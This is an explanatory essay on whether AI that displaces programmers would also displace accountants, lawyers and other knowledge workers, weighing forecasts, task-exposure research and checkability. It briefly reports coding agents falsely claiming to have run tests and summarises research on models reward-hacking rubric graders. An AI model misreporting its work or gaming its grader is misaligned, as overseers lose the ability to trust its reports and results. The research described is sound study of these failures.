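# Would AI that displaces programmers displace other knowledge workers too? The evidence, and what it means for choosing a fallback career

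## The question and the terms it needs

In the early 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems became able to write working computer programs, and programmers began to worry about their jobs. Many programmers, and many people considering the field, now wonder whether to prepare for a second occupation. The obvious candidates are other office jobs, such as accounting, law or finance, which require similar education and pay similarly. Whether this plan would help depends on whether, and how soon, AI that displaced programmers would displace workers in those jobs too.

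In 2023, a former copywriter somewhat past mid-career asked on an online forum whether to retrain as a software engineer. Their last employer, a marketing agency, had been testing AI writing tools and seemed likely to try doing without a full-time writer. Every engineer the copywriter had asked said AI was no threat to their own job, though many added that it might become one in twenty or thirty years. The copywriter did not find this very reassuring, since copywriters had been saying much the same until recently.

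One software engineer replied that either AI cannot automate software engineers for a while, or it will automate every other career quite soon after them. If an AI and a non-technical colleague who knew the business could together replace the engineer at coding, the engineer expected something like a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, within five years. The engineer also remarked that perhaps 30% of the job consisted of automating other people's jobs. Software was therefore a pretty good bet. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

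1. To displace programmers, an AI needs broad ability. It has to work out what a business wants, weigh one design against another and catch its own mistakes, as well as write code.
2. An AI with ability that broad would displace most other knowledge workers soon afterwards.
3. So if AI does displace programmers, a fallback career in other knowledge work will not outlast programming by much.
4. If AI does not displace programmers, nobody needs the fallback.
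5. Therefore a fallback in knowledge work protects little, and software remains a reasonable bet.

Two arguments link the displacement of programmers to the displacement of other knowledge workers, and either could fail without the other. The first is that the abilities overlap, so an AI good enough for programming is good enough for most desk work. The second is that firms automate work with software, so cheap and plentiful software would speed up the automation of everything else.

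The argument is conditional, so someone who thinks AI will never displace programmers can accept every step. It also covers only knowledge work, so it doesn't apply to a programmer who retrains as an electrician. The claim that software remains a reasonable bet requires a further assumption, that AI would not displace programmers much earlier than workers in the alternative occupations. If programmers lost their jobs in 2028 and accountants kept theirs until 2040, the copywriter would have done better to study accounting.

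### Occupations and their tasks

An *occupation* is a kind of job, such as paralegal, and a *task* is one of the activities that make it up. O*NET's description of *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* includes the tasks of investigating facts, preparing legal documents and researching precedent. An AI system may be excellent at researching precedent but very bad at getting a reluctant witness to talk, so most recent research on AI and jobs starts from tasks and builds up to occupations.

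O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the usual source for both. It is a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. By its own account, it has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, and is updated quarterly. According to the Department of Labor, the information comes from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, supplemented in some cases by experts on the occupation.

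The O*NET entry for software developers shows why the distinction between occupation and task matters. It lists seventeen tasks, and only three are plainly about designing, writing, changing or testing software. Six consist of dealing with other people, including conferring with engineers and managers, consulting customers, supervising staff and training users. Most of the rest are analysis, planning and paperwork. The number of tasks is a poor guide to hours, and a junior developer may spend most of the week on those three. Even so, the claim that AI can write code is different from the claim that it can do a software developer's job.

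"Programmer" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay from June 2026, points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has tracked programmers separately from software engineers for over two decades. Programmers in this narrow sense mostly carry out a design, while software engineers also help decide what to build and make sure it works. People who argue about AI and programming jobs generally mean both groups, so a finding about programmers in the narrow sense may not apply to software engineers.

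*Knowledge work* is work whose main product is information or decisions, done mostly at a computer. Accounting, copy-editing and programming count, but plumbing and nursing do not, although nurses type many notes. Programmers draw the line in about the same place. In June 2025, in the thread *What is your fallback job if AI takes away your career?* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called 7402 asked the others to assume that any career spent reading on a screen and typing on a keyboard would disappear. The replies included plumber, electrician, dog trainer, cook and airline pilot, the last from a 46-year-old who was about to start.

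### Exposure, adoption and displacement

*Exposure* is the extent to which AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks. Researchers typically score each task by whether an AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. The scores indicate where AI might plausibly apply. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) build an index of this kind from O*NET's tasks in *Who Counts as Exposed?* They state explicitly that exposure is not displacement, actual adoption or a forecast of wages.

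*Adoption* means that people have started using AI for the work. *Displacement* is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because AI does work they did. The fall may come through layoffs or a stop in hiring.

Suppose a law firm has nine paralegals, and an AI system can summarise case files in a quarter of the usual time. The task is exposed to AI whether or not anyone at the firm uses the system. If the partners forbid it because the files are confidential, there is exposure without adoption. If they allow it and the paralegals use it every day, but the firm takes on more cases with the same nine people, there is adoption without displacement. Displacement occurs if the caseload stays the same and the firm leaves the next three vacancies unfilled, so that employment falls from nine to six. The firm has dismissed nobody in this case, and the loss falls on the three people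 it would otherwise have hired.

So exposure alone does not determine whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall, or by how much. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on what colleges should teach, defines displacement as the net reduction in demand for labour after AI has both substituted for people on some tasks and made people more productive. There can be no net reduction, or employment can even grow, if cheaper work brings in enough new customers.

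Records of how people use AI products measure adoption more closely than exposure scores do, but they still don't measure job loss. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) notes that even when such records are corrected for the mix of occupations among a product's users, they do not show what share of workers' time AI has taken over, how productive the use is, or how employers respond when a task becomes cheaper. Researchers can also study the steps between exposure and job loss separately. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) does this for European workplaces, treating exposure, workers' uptake of AI and changes in their job tasks as separate quantities. A newspaper headline that a job is "80% exposed" covers only the first of these.

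### Fallbacks, shared risk and lag

A *fallback career* is an occupation that a person prepares for in case they lose their present or intended one. For example, a programmer might take evening classes in bookkeeping. The preparation takes time and money whether or not the person ever needs the fallback, and it is worth little if the fallback is lost at the same time as the original occupation.

*Shared risk* is the degree to which losing one occupation to AI makes the loss of another more likely. One of the programmers who answered 7402, a 36-year-old interested in personal finance, thought its shared risk with software development was high, expecting an AI that took over software development to take over personal finance too. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting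 and law require much the same general abilities, so people could move to the other two if a technology disrupted only one of them, but not if it disrupted all three at once. Programming and dog training, by contrast, presumably share little risk.

*Lag* is the time between the displacement of one occupation and that of another. If AI displaced most programmers in 2028 and most accountants in 2033, the lag would be five years. A programmer who waited until 2028 to begin two years of retraining would get three years of work as an accountant. Any estimate of what a fallback is worth needs both lag and shared risk, which are easy to confuse. Two occupations might both be nearly certain to be displaced eventually, but fifteen years apart, which is long enough to pay off much of a mortgage.

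Programming also doesn't have to be the first occupation AI displaces. In 2023, AI tools already seemed to be replacing copywriters while most engineers felt secure, so for a copywriter leaving the trade then, software was the fallback.

### Two readings of "AI displaces programmers"

Much of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in "AI displaces programmers", which can mean that nearly all programming jobs disappear or that their number falls by, say, a third. People who lose their jobs in either case will say that AI took them, but the two outcomes require very different capabilities from the technology.

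The US employed 1,693,800 software developers in 2024, according to O*NET. If nearly all of those jobs disappeared, perhaps a few tens of thousands would remain, and AI would have to do almost all of the seventeen listed tasks, including talking with customers. If a third disappeared, about 565,000 jobs would go and 1.13 million would remain. If demand for software stayed the same, each remaining developer would then need to be 50% more productive. An AI that wrote and tested code quickly under supervision might make that possible even if it were useless at finding out what a customer needs. If demand for software also rose by half, the same productivity gain would eliminate no jobs.

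A participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that many engineers could lose their jobs even if AI doesn't replace all of software engineering, because making the best engineers twice as efficient would replace many average ones.

The engineer's 2023 argument looks fairly strong if AI displaces nearly all programmers. An AI that could do everything a software developer does would have to be very capable in general, and it would be odd if it displaced only programmers. The argument is much weaker if AI displaces a third of them, because the premise that displacing programmers takes broad ability is then false, or at least unsupported. Without that premise, it doesn't follow that other knowledge workers must soon be displaced too.

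This doesn't make other knowledge work safe. A tool that speeds up the drafting of code may well speed up the drafting of contracts and audit reports, and those occupations could shrink by a third over the same years. But even if accountancy shrank that much, firms would still hire accountants. It would be a worse fallback than before, because displaced programmers would face more competition for fewer vacancies, but still much better than having no fallback.

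The two people in the 2023 exchange seem to have had different events in mind. The engineer meant a world where AI had almost fully automated software engineering. The copywriter had asked, elsewhere in the same discussion, whether companies would finish their products with fewer engineers. The copywriter later reported taking some introductory courses and then giving up the plan. Technology companies were laying people off, graduates of short coding courses were struggling to find work, and a junior programmer might soon be worth little more to an employer than a language model. Such conditions can shut a newcomer out of a reasonably healthy occupation even if no AI of broad ability exists.

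### Three views of what would follow

The positions people take on the wider question fall into three groups.

Some people think that AI that displaces programmers would displace most other knowledge workers within a few years. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up, calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" and applies this to fallback careers: "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too."

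Others think programming jobs would disappear early and many other jobs considerably later. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, expects AI to transform knowledge work but thinks full automation will come to other fields more slowly than Shumer expects.

Still others think that most occupations, including programming, would change a great deal but survive. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that AI takes over a growing share of the execution while people still decide what to make and are accountable for the result.

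Whether AI that displaces programmers also displaces other knowledge workers depends partly on whether its skill at programming carries over to their work. If whatever makes an AI better at code also makes it better at law and accounting, programmers, lawyers and accountants are more likely to be displaced together. That is less likely if progress at code depends on something peculiar to code, such as the ease of testing it automatically. The outcome also depends on how fast employers adopt AI. If a bank or hospital takes ten years to trust a capable system, any displacement there will lag the system's abilities by ten years. Finally, it depends on how much of each occupation AI cannot do, and whether cheaper output creates enough new demand to keep people busy with that remaining work.

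The answers may differ depending on how capable AI is. Someone could consistently expect programmers and accountants to keep changed versions of their jobs while AI still needs supervision, and to lose those jobs within a year or two of each other once it no longer does.

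## The case that most knowledge jobs would go soon after programming

The engineer argued in 2023 that programming is connected to other desk work because the abilities overlap and because firms automate work with software. People who hold this view today usually add that AI can speed up AI research. They support the claim that the abilities overlap by pointing to how companies build AI models and what software engineers do all day.

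### Shumer's essay

The best-known statement of this view is Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which he posted on X on 10 February 2026. Fortune ran a shortened version the next day. robertyjlai (2026), a blogger who translated parts of the longer text into Chinese, put its views at more than 87 million by late June.

Shumer's main evidence is his own work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He says he describes an app to the AI in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. By then the AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons and reworked whatever fell short. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding it and making corrections. He expects the same to happen next in law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis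 and customer service. He attributes his estimate of one to five years to the people building the systems, and says some of them expect it to take less time. In the longer text, he says he thinks less time is more likely.

Outside software, Shumer has less evidence. He cites the managing partner of a large law firm, who spends hours a day with AI and expects it to do most of his work before long. He also cites Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That forecast leaves out senior staff, and Shumer himself claims only that AI is coming for "significant parts" of jobs done on a screen, not all of them. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market in July, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*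 (2026). His view doesn't support the short end of Amodei's range, though it hardly refutes a forecast with years left to run.

Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, also objects to Shumer's evidence about coding, because it leaves out a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Programmers in that study believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But Fortune (2026) reported that same month that developers at leading technology companies had, like Shumer, largely stopped writing code line by line. They still built software by directing AI systems that wrote the code, and Shumer still decides which app he wants. His essay is therefore decent evidence that AI took over a programmer's main task, but much weaker evidence that it displaced programmers.

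### One model for many occupations

AI companies train general models that customers use to write programs, draft legal documents and analyse accounts. A new version that is better at following a long chain of reasoning helps all of these customers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier but now write most of the code major AI companies use, and that finance, law, translation and many other fields have seen similar gains. In *Coding is a Meta-Task* (2026), Miessler goes further. He considers coding a structured form of problem solving, so he thinks a model that gets better at it gets better at everything.

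The methods people develop for using AI on code may spread as well. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes an in-house tool at a hedge fund that sets anywhere from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, to work together on software. Its author expects such teams to change knowledge work in general. (He consults for the fund, which has a large stake in Anthropic.)

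Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* highlights the claim in Amodei's January essay that AI went from mediocre to very strong at coding and is now improving in the same way across white-collar work. AI might then displace people according to their general ability, whatever their profession. If so, changing occupation would do little good, because a programmer who moved into accounting would have the same general ability and face the same competition from AI.

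This argument assumes that the gains in coding come from general improvements in AI models. Code is unusually easy to check automatically, so some of the gains may come from practice that a model cannot get in other fields. Even if a model improves at everything, it could become good enough for some occupations years before others.

One reply is that companies can create the practice material. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) proposes that a company pay enough people to let it record them doing whatever task it wants to automate, then add the recordings to the next round of training. This is a good answer to the claim that AI could never learn accounting, but weaker evidence that it would do so soon after programming. Recruiting accountants, recording them and training the model would all take time, and companies would presumably start with the occupations they expected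 to be most profitable to automate. Occupations would then be automated one after another, though perhaps in quick succession.

### Cheap software

Much office work survives because automating it costs more than it saves. Suppose an insurer pays clerks to copy details from claim forms into a database. Custom software would cost $300,000 and save $60,000 a year, so it would take five years to pay for itself, and the insurer doesn't buy it. If AI cut the price to $30,000, the software would pay for itself in six months. If the same happened at every firm with a tedious process, displacing programmers would lead directly to displacing clerks, analysts and bookkeepers. The clerks' supervisor might not even need a technical colleague, since Shumer says anyone can now describe an app and have a working version in an hour.

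The calculation depends on programming being most of the cost. If programming accounts for only $100,000 of the $300,000, and the rest pays for cleaning up old records, checking results, training staff and satisfying the regulator, the project would still cost $200,000 even if programming were free. The insurer would need three years and four months to recover that, and might still decide against the project.

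There is some evidence that obstacles other than writing code matter. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October report in the technology publication Ars Technica on a study of AI coding agents. The agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all and could not keep up. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón adds obstacles that come after the software is finished: procurement, liability, regulation and inertia. Shumer concedes some of this. He expects displacement to take longer in heavily regulated industries and in work where someone has to sign off and take legal responsibility, but he thinks such barriers only "buy time."

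A firm that adopts the software displaces workers only if it uses the time saved to employ fewer people. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that firms can often choose between doing the same thing with fewer people and doing more with the same number, and that the market will eventually produce both.

A proponent can answer that review is a bottleneck only because AI still needs human reviewers. An AI that had really displaced programmers would check its own code, and could probably also clean up the insurer's records. That seems right, and it would remove some of the obstacles outside programming, though not the regulator.

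Cheap software could also displace other workers before programmers lose their jobs. An insurer could use it to replace its clerks while its programmers were busier than ever, which is roughly why the engineer in 2023 thought software was a good bet. For a programmer considering a move into clerical work, that would be worse than both jobs disappearing at the same time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

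Much of the work at an AI company consists of writing code and running experiments. An AI that does this well helps the company build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the next one. This would shorten the time between programmers losing their jobs and other knowledge workers losing theirs, even if skill at coding did not by itself carry over to other work. If accountants would otherwise lose their jobs ten years after programmers, a fivefold speedup in research might reduce that to two years.

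The most detailed forecast along these lines comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. It uses a series of milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
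- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If both arrived in the same year, a programmer who started a two-year accounting course when the first arrived would not have finished before accounting could be automated too.

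These forecasts change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put even the Automated Coder at mid-2028. Until November he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given that a chance of under 4%. They then projected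 forward in several ways:

| What the method extends or uses | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up from AI that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in software research for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
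| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Several of these dates depend on the same report, so the evidence for them is thinner than their agreement suggests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

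Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then came to doubt them. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts the informal staff polls, where the reported speed-up reached twelvefold. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

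For accountants and lawyers, his more important objection is that METR studied only AI research. Its report contains no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce an AI able to do everyone else's work, and every date in the table is for the researcher. Progress in other fields might have to wait for data from those fields. Suppose the ten-year lag between displacing programmers and displacing accountants consisted of six years of research and four years of gathering data and persuading employers. Research five times as fast would then cut the lag to a little over five years instead of two, and someone who retrained could get several years of work from the new career.

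Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that whoever has an AI that can take over AI research can use it to build better AIs, and so will quickly have one that can do all white-collar work. He puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. They are partly talking about different things, since an AI may be able to do a job years before employers use it for that job. The AI Futures Project defines its last milestone by what an AI *could* automate, so its forecast for that milestone doesn't include those years.

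### The rest of a software engineer's job

Software engineers often take comfort in how little of their job is coding. Unlike chess, software engineering involves many different tasks. A statement that Willison (2026) published on his blog lists the harder parts as understanding systems, tracking down baffling bugs, designing software that survives heavy use and knowing what should be built. In an online discussion of career advice for software engineers, one participant estimated that many senior engineers spend less than 20% of their time on code. Another expected AI to replace engineers fully in the end, but not before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.

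An AI that could find out what customers need, settle priorities between departments and keep a project on schedule would have most of the abilities of a project manager, a business analyst or a management consultant. A participant in another online discussion called programming "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general AI could do it. On this account, many other things people do are also AGI-complete, and AI would become able to do all of them at around the same time, rather than taking some of these jobs in four years and the others seven years later.

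This is the most persuasive of the four mechanisms if AI displaces nearly all programmers, but it fails if AI displaces a third of them. An AI that wrote perfect code instantly but could do nothing else would let a senior engineer who spends 20% of the week on code get through at most 25% more work. A junior who spends 80% of the week on code could get through five times as much. An employer with a fixed amount of work would then need far fewer juniors, so the AI would displace them even though it couldn't talk to a customer.

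People are also poor judges of which tasks need general intelligence. The participant who called programming AGI-complete thought that good self-driving cars might be too. Driverless taxis have since begun operating in several American cities, but AI has not replaced office workers there.

The best reply is that partial displacement would be only a stage. In chess, a human and a computer together could for a time beat a computer alone, but computers then became so strong that the human added nothing. Shumer thinks software is well on the way to that point. In the passages robertyjlai translated, he says a model released in February 2026 had something that felt like judgement and taste. If AI comes to supply the judgement as well as the code, the remaining engineers and most other office workers would be at risk together. But a junior programmer who loses a job at the start of that stage needs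 an income until it ends, and we can't tell from the chess comparison whether that would take one year or fifteen.

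## The case that jobs would go at different times

People who expect jobs to go at different times can agree with Shumer about how capable AI will become. But they think some occupations have features that would delay displacement long enough to make a well-chosen fallback worthwhile, and that people can recognise these features in advance. The feature they mention most is how easily a computer can check the work.

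### Why code came early

AI companies improve their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which means training a model by grading its attempts. For code, the company typically gives the model a programming problem that comes with automatic tests. The model writes, say, sixteen programs. A computer tests each one and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. Nobody has to read the programs, so the company can repeat this on a very large scale.

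Coding meets the three conditions for this kind of practice that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically.

A contract does badly on the last condition, because a lawyer may find out whether a clause protects the client only if somebody sues, perhaps six years later. A treatment plan fails the first condition, because a doctor can't return a patient to last month and try a different drug. A company can test a marketing campaign on real customers, but each attempt costs money and takes weeks, and sales also depend on what competitors are doing.

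Two other things made code easier to automate. Programmers had already published huge amounts of it, often with tests and long arguments about its faults, and models learned from this before any reinforcement learning began. Many contracts are public too, but few come with a record of how they turned out. Programmers also control their own tools. Kahn observes that the keenest advocates of automation have been developers who work alone or at young AI companies, with few old systems or compliance rules. Such a developer can install a coding agent in an afternoon, but a nurse can't connect an AI agent to the hospital's records.

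Even for code, the tests are incomplete. Kahn notes that a program can pass them and still be inefficient or insecure, and that coding agents sometimes falsely report having run them. Tests also can't show whether the customer wanted the program. So although checkability explains why AI learned to write code early, it doesn't show that AI would displace programmers early, because much of their job is as hard to check as a lawyer's.

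### Two explanations of the lag

Shumer and Kahn agree that code came first but disagree about why. Shumer thinks AI companies chose to work on code first because it helps them build the next model. By Kahn's account, Shumer expects the same gains in other fields, sometimes about a year later. If the lag came only from the companies' priorities, it could be short, since they could turn to accounting whenever they liked.

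Kahn replies that Shumer leaves out the automatic tests that programmers have. "There are no compilers for law," he writes. AI companies pay millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruit accountants, lawyers and doctors to give feedback on models' answers, and this is much slower than running a test. Kahn also doubts that human reviewers can make up for the lack of tests, because as AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers become complacent and miss more of those that remain. He expects AI to stay an assistant in many fields until they have something similar to programmers' tests.

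General measures of AI progress don't show whether Shumer or Kahn is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Companies had deliberately targeted those two fields, and both are easy to check, so Shumer and Kahn would each have predicted this result.

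Better evidence would come from work that AI companies want to automate but can't easily check. METR included some in its November 2026 tests, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. AI companies want to automate this design work, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the failure. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results favour Kahn, although they cover only two tasks. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that models were getting better at work that is hard to score. The lag on such work seems to be real, but it may be shrinking.

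### Which other work an AI can practise

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) extend the argument to the whole US economy. They had a language model score 17,951 O*NET tasks on how feasible it would be to train an AI to do them by reinforcement learning. The eight criteria include how objectively the result can be checked, how easy the setting is to simulate and how quickly feedback arrives. They then averaged the task scores within each occupation to give it a score from 0 to 100.

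| Occupation or group | Score |
|---|---|
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 70.2 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations (average) | 56.1 |
| Office and administrative support (average) | 53.2 |
| Business and financial occupations (average) | 50.4 |
| Installation and maintenance (average) | 11.7 |
| Construction (average) | 7.6 |

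This makes bookkeeping look like a poor fallback for a programmer. Payroll and tax work follow explicit rules and have right answers, so an AI can practise them at least as easily as programming. Business and financial occupations, which include accounting, score only about six points below computing. If checkability determined the order in which jobs went, many of the usual office fallbacks would last little or no longer than programming.

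Some knowledge work looks harder for AI to practise. Among tasks that don't need a body, the biggest differences from older exposure scores are in research, engineering and writing, including the work of physicists, medical scientists and editors. AI saves time on these tasks, but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

Writers' work is also hard to check, which is a problem for the argument because in 2023 copywriters were among the first to feel threatened. They probably felt threatened because models had already learned to write passable copy by imitating text on the internet, and some employers were happy with that. An occupation can therefore go early even if its work is hard to check, as long as buyers don't need work much better than imitation provides.

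The low scores for construction partly reflect an assumption, since any task that needs a body automatically gets a zero. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also say that their index shows where reinforcement learning can be used, and that costs determine when it will be. A company has to pay for a task's practice environment only once, however many people do the task, so common tasks are more attractive to automate than rare ones. An obscure speciality might last for years because no company has paid to build an environment for it.

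theahura proposed recording people at work, and Meta has already begun capturing its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. Start-ups build imitation workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where an AI can practise a whole office job.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that some work would still be automated much later than the rest. In its model, data from automated tasks makes AI better at those tasks and also helps it take over new ones. But even where AI eventually takes over everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it might take ten years to fall from 20% to 10% and another twenty to reach 5%. The result doesn't show which occupations would include the remaining tasks.

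### Graders in place of tests

One objection is that AI companies don't need a compiler for law if they have a good enough grader. They can have experts write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have a second model decide which criteria an answer meets. For a question about a tenant's dispute, stating the right notice period might be worth 5 points, citing the right statute 3, and mentioning the deposit 2. An answer that gives the right notice period and mentions the deposit but cites the wrong statute earns 7 points out of 10, so the reward is 0.7. The company can then use these rewards for reinforcement learning, much as it does with code.

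Model graders are often about as consistent as experts. Kahn cites a test of professional tasks in which human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He concludes that such a grader might be wrong in a third of cases. That seems too harsh, because the experts disagreed 29% of the time, so they can't always be right either, and much of the grader's 34% is presumably the same kind of disagreement.

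Medicine shows a similar pattern. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), agreement between model graders and clinicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, but only from 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other only slightly more on those tasks.

The best reply is that a grader can be fairly accurate until a model starts training against it. The model then learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weaker grader and once with a stronger one, and used three leading models as independent judges. In medicine, the share of newly earned credits that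 all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker grader. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a strong grader didn't solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers the model gave before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate. In law, that could mean a memo that mentions every relevant issue but gets several wrong.

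*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, found another weakness in model graders. Its main grader passed a test of whether it could stand in for a human marker on answers written by people, but failed the same test against an expert's marks on answers written by models. The failure is the relevant result for training, because a model in training produces all the answers itself.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random selection of grading criteria at each training step, so that the model can't simply learn a template that satisfies the whole list. Stronger models should also be better graders. So grading will probably shorten the lag, most of all in fields where experts agree on what a good answer looks like. Where they disagree, a company can still train a model to please some of them.

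### Todd's reasons that some skills would last

Checkability is only one of several possible causes of delay. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed others in its June 2025 article *How not to lose your job to AI*. The first is a lack of training data. The internet holds vast amounts of text but no comparable record of physical movement, and collecting one means building many robots and having them move around. The second is that some projects, such as founding a company, are long and ill-defined, with few obviously right answers and success that takes years to measure.

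His other reasons would apply even to a very capable AI. The law may require a person to take responsibility for a decision, and professional bodies may lobby to keep that requirement. People may want a human nanny or priest. Police officers, teachers and nurses have to be physically present. Robots also take time to build. Todd puts production in the millions and the number needed to automate all manual work at about a billion.

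He doesn't treat these as guarantees. Most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, he says, but most end up with a recording because it costs much less. Some of his acquaintances already use a chatbot as their main therapist.

Several of Todd's statements about what AI couldn't do are out of date. He wrote that even in software engineering, AI could manage only tasks that take a person about an hour. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate that a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about twelve hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Todd also wrote that models were not great at novel conceptual insights. That is no longer true in mathematics, where AI has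 since solved long-standing open problems.

Todd updated his view in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. He said AI could now do software tasks lasting several hours, but repeated that it played Pokémon worse than most children and said it was still a long way from doing most jobs. He expected jobs to decline at different times, with physical and service jobs lasting longest. He warned against leaving a field too early, because work that AI can't yet do may become more valuable for a while before it declines.

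One of his illustrations in that interview shows how the lag between jobs could be short. In it, AI can do 0.5% of a job at first, and that share grows eightfold every year, reaching 4% after one year, 32% after two, and nearly everything after three. At that rate, if AI can do 32% of a programmer's job and 4% of an accountant's, the accountant is only one year behind. If the share only doubled each year, the accountant would be three years behind.

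If AI improves eightfold a year, it would have to start out more than a billion times worse at accounting than at programming to lag ten years behind. Long lags therefore have to come from obstacles that shrink more slowly than AI improves, such as licensing laws or a shortage of robots. Scarce data and long projects could cause long lags only if progress on them is much slower than it has been on software.

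### Four occupations in order

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to particular jobs. The entries below are rough judgements about typical work in each occupation.

| Criterion | Programmer | Paralegal | Nurse | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine check the result? | Mostly, for code | Partly | Rarely | Often, with instruments |
| Is there data to learn from? | Plenty, much of it public | Plenty, much of it confidential | Notes, but little on hands-on care | Manuals, but little on hands-on work |
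| Are projects long and ill-defined? | Often | Less often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Who is legally responsible? | Usually the employer | The supervising lawyer | Partly the nurse | Partly the electrician |
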